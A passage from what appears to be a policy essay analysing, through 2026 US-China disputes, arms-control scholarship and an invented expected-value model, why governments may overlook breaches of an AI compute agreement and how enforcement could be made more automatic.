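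The two disputes of July 2026 come closest to a controlled comparison, but they differ in at least three ways. Kratsios blamed a company, whereas a complaint about rare earths would have blamed Xi's government. Trump had no AI agreement to defend, but he had called the trade truce a massive victory. Beijing could also answer a complaint about minerals by withholding more of them. The comparison suggests that some mixture of these differences mattered, but it can't show how much each one did.

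In all six cases, it was also the American government that had to decide whether to accuse. Its officials talk to reporters, its legislators hold hearings and its archives eventually open. The cases are much weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat an American breach, although its restraint over the November chip rules suggests that it faces some of the same pressures.

### Silences that never leaked

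A newspaper exposed the ring-magnet sale, and unnamed officials told reporters about the shelved sanctions and the complaints over rare earths. Some of those officials probably talked because they disliked the policy. If everyone involved had agreed with staying silent, nobody would have had that reason to talk. The table may therefore be missing the cases where the pressures to stay silent were strongest.

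Outsiders could greatly underestimate how often governments overlook breaches. Suppose a government detects 20 breaches, accuses the violator in ten cases and overlooks the other ten. If the public learns of all ten accusations but only two of the overlooked breaches, an outsider would conclude that the government overlooked two of 12 breaches, or 17 per cent, when it actually overlooked 50 per cent.

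The cases are also biased in the other direction, because five of the six were chosen because a particular pressure was visible or suspected. They therefore can't show how often a government feels such pressure and acts anyway. Koch and colleagues concede a similar problem with their own four cases, which all involve violations, but reply that arms control agreements nobody ever violated are rare. That is a fair defence of their claim that cheating is hard to deter, but it doesn't show how often governments let cheating pass.

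Carnegie and Carson's study of secret nuclear programmes comes closer to showing how often governments hide what they know, because it draws on declassified files. The US government hid what it knew in five of their 13 cases. That figure still depends on which files the government has released, and one country's handling of nuclear weapons may be a poor guide to how governments would treat covert AI work.

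### Adding the pressures together

The decision rule can show how several pressures might together keep a government silent even if none would do so alone. The numbers in this example are invented. State A has evidence that state B is conducting a forbidden training run, and it is 90 per cent sure that the charge is true (p). Exposing a real breach has a benefit of 100 (V), and making a false charge does harm of 50 (F). An accusation would also do harm of 10 through lost trade (T), 20 through a renewed race (R) and 10 through damage to the leader's political standing (L).

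Before those three losses, the expected value of accusing is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. The losses total 40, so A accuses B.

We can split p into the chance that the work is forbidden, initially 90 per cent, and the chance that B's government is responsible, initially 100 per cent. Ambiguous computing lowers the first chance to 62 per cent, the figure reached earlier for a data centre with two independent signs of a breach. B's use of a private company lowers the second to 70 per cent. The other three changes raise the losses T and R to 30 each and L to 20.

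| Change from the baseline | Expected value of accusing | Losses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 40 | Accuse |
| Doubt about the work | 43 | 40 | Accuse |
| Doubt about the state's role | 44.5 | 40 | Accuse |
| More trade at risk | 85 | 60 | Accuse |
| Greater fear of a race | 85 | 50 | Accuse |
| Greater stake for the leader | 85 | 50 | Accuse |
| All three larger losses, no new doubt | 85 | 80 | Accuse |
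| Both doubts | 15 | 40 | Stay silent |
| All five changes | 15 | 80 | Stay silent |

No single change is enough to keep A silent, but the two doubts together are. Multiplying their probabilities gives about 0.43 (0.62 × 0.7), so A now thinks the full charge is more likely false than true. Either doubt combined with any one of the larger losses also keeps A silent, but two larger losses without a doubt do not. In total, seven of the ten possible pairs of changes lead to silence.

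This depends on the size of the changes. If the trade at risk rose above 55 instead of to 30, A would stay silent for that reason alone. A country might well be in that position if it relied on B for nearly all of a mineral its factories needed.

The row with all three larger losses may be the most realistic. A still accuses, but accusing beats silence by only 5, and each percentage point of certainty is worth 1.5, so A would stay silent if the analysts were 86 per cent sure instead of 90. Its officials could then truthfully say that better evidence would have changed their minds, even though trade, the fear of a race and politics were the reasons they needed it. An official whose department promotes trade, like those who doubted the case in 1996, could help keep A silent without lying about the evidence, by judging it a little more strictly.

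### Whether higher stakes would break the silence

With all five changes, A accuses only if V is above about 249.5, because 0.434V − 0.566 × 50 must exceed 80.

The stakes in AI could be that high. If A's leaders think a secret run could give B a lasting military advantage, exposing it could easily matter two and a half times as much to them as exposing an ordinary treaty breach.

However, the same beliefs would raise F and R. Suppose F stays at half of V and R at 30 per cent of it, as in the example with all five changes. Raising V by 100 then adds 43 to the value of accusing but subtracts 28 through the risk of a false charge and 30 through the race, so A becomes less willing to accuse as the stakes rise.

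If A could restore its original certainty of 90 per cent, the same increase in stakes would add 90 and subtract 5 and 30, so A would become more willing to speak. In this example, higher stakes make A more willing to accuse its partner if its certainty is above about 53 per cent, and less willing if it is below. So people who expect the danger of AI to make governments enforce an agreement are also relying on verification to provide enough certainty.

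In the original example with all five changes, and with F and R fixed, A needs a V of 250 before it will accuse. Better technology would lower that to about 156 if it let inspectors remove the new doubt about the work. Better treaty language would lower it to 160 if it made B answerable for every company on its territory. With both, A would need a V of only 94, so it would accuse at the original value of 100.

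### What a violator would expect

B will estimate for itself what A is likely to do. Suppose that A detects 80 per cent of violations and that each penalty it imposes is three times what B gained by cheating. If A penalises a share r of the violations it detects, the expected penalty is 0.8 × r × 3, or 2.4r, times the gain. B therefore gains on average by cheating if r is below 1 / 2.4, or about 42 per cent.

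Detecting 95 per cent of violations would lower the required response rate only to 35 per cent. The size of the penalty matters more. If the penalty is twice B's gain, A must respond to 63 per cent of detected violations. If it only equals B's gain, A cannot deter B even by responding every time, because some violations go undetected.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reach the same basic condition for a simpler case in which punishment is certain. The violator must lose at least as much from the penalty as it could gain from the violation. The penalty need not equal the harm to the injured state or copy the violation. A treaty that allows A one extra training run for each of B's may therefore look fair but fail to deter violations.

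Publicity alone is unlikely to hurt B three times as much as a successful secret run would help it. Some American officials feared that Beijing would take months of inaction over trade as permission to demand more, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump's Aides See China Cheating On Trade, But Shun Reprisal*. A government that studied the six cases would probably expect an accusation and doubt that much would follow.

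A heavier penalty might look like the November rule on overseas computing, though that rule was not a punishment. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027, according to a source quoted by The Business Times. But such a penalty may work less well the next time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, while the move to domestic chips could leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions later.

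B can also choose a way of cheating that makes a response less likely. It can put the run in a busy commercial data centre, have a private company operate it, and sign a trade deal with A beforehand. In the worked example, B needs only one source of doubt and one larger loss to keep A silent.

### Reaching a deal and enforcing it

Trade ties and personally committed leaders can help two rivals reach an agreement. Each side can offer the other something it wants, and a leader who expects credit for a deal will overrule reluctant officials. Once the agreement takes effect, the same ties and leaders make it harder to enforce.

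Wendy Cutler, the former trade negotiator, said the United States had "disarmed" itself in its trade truce with China and that its options for action were now sharply constrained, NDTV Profit reported. After the September summit the two governments proposed cutting tariffs on $60 billion of goods, but they had not finalised the plan by early November, according to AsiaOne. Beijing said it was open to buying more American farm goods if the cuts went ahead. Such a package would reward both countries for keeping the truce. It would also give American farmers and exporters more to lose the next time Washington considered accusing China.

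Beijing has treated Trump himself as an asset. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent in November by meeting him at the airport in Shenzhen. In the same article, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls, which other parts of the administration were pushing for. An AI agreement might need this sort of friendship between leaders, and B could later rely on it for protection.

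A committed leader can also protect a deal by lowering what it requires. Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the White House no longer spoke of eliminating China's rare-earth controls, only of addressing shortages. The president of A could similarly decide that B's suspicious run was a kind of research the cap was never meant to cover.

Governments can still enforce agreements despite these pressures. Washington issued its rule on overseas computing days before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders still met warmly. Trade also gives a government something to withhold, since A can threaten to cut off chips or customers only if B already buys from it or sells to it. Enforcement depends on which side would suffer more if relations broke down and which cares more about the violation. Koch and colleagues think such differences in stakes and resolve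 may matter more than anything else. In three of their four cases, the violator cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. For instance, several members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume profitable relations with Iraq a few years after the Gulf War.

The strategist Colin Gray argued that worthwhile arms control is possible only between states that don't need it, because the rivalry that makes limits desirable also prevents them. That goes too far, since the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they signed the INF Treaty. The treaty did fail later, after relations had worsened.

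### Why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement

There is a respectable case for overlooking some violations. Downs and colleagues describe a "managerial school" of scholars who found that states mostly keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. These scholars trace most breaches to unclear wording, limited administrative capacity or social and economic changes that governments can't control, and they recommend consultation and technical help. Two of them, Abram and Antonia Chayes, warned that retaliating over a minor breach could start a long exchange of reprisals that did more damage than the breach.

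Downs and colleagues accept the finding but dispute the lesson. They imagine a school board member who compares concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep, so a good record on easy treaties can't show how they would behave under a hard one.

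They measure an agreement's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. A cap set above the largest training run anyone plans would be shallow, while one that made companies cancel models they were about to train would be deep. The first company to cheat on the deep cap could gain a great deal.

In their model of a tariff treaty, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods. A threat to abandon it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Larger cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Even a threat to abandon the treaty permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures are specific to this invented example, but the reasoning applies to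 any agreement in which each side does better by cheating while the other complies.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was among the most ambitious arms agreements of its time, and it was violated many times. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics held back its response to those it knew about or suspected. The INF Treaty and the later cuts in long-range nuclear weapons look like counterexamples because they were deep but had no provisions for punishment. Writing in 1996, Downs and colleagues doubted that those treaties were as deep as they seemed, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons no longer existed. Russia's later conduct fits that doubt, although one broken treaty doesn't prove the theory.

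Governments have their own reasons for keeping penalties weak. In trade, according to Downs and colleagues, leaders expect that they will sometimes want to break the rules to satisfy a powerful industry, so they agree to penalties high enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat occasionally. A government that thought it might one day want a secret training run would be similarly reluctant to agree to a severe penalty for one.

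One remedy is to make the response automatic. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, a state that wins a dispute can get permission to retaliate unless every member objects. Under the previous system, the losing state could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. But a powerful member can disable such a system. The United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, so the body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019.

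Another option is to give the decision to people who have little to lose by acting. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. Then a new convention required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and allowed ports to detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Almost all tankers complied with the equipment rule. A port inspector could check the certificate without worrying about a trade war or a summit, so T, R and L were close to zero.

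An AI agreement could use the same approach by requiring chip suppliers and cloud companies to cut off any site without a valid inspection certificate. That would work best against a company that depends on foreign computing, as Moonshot does. It would do much less against a government that already had chips and a data centre on its own soil, because no foreign inspector could impound them.
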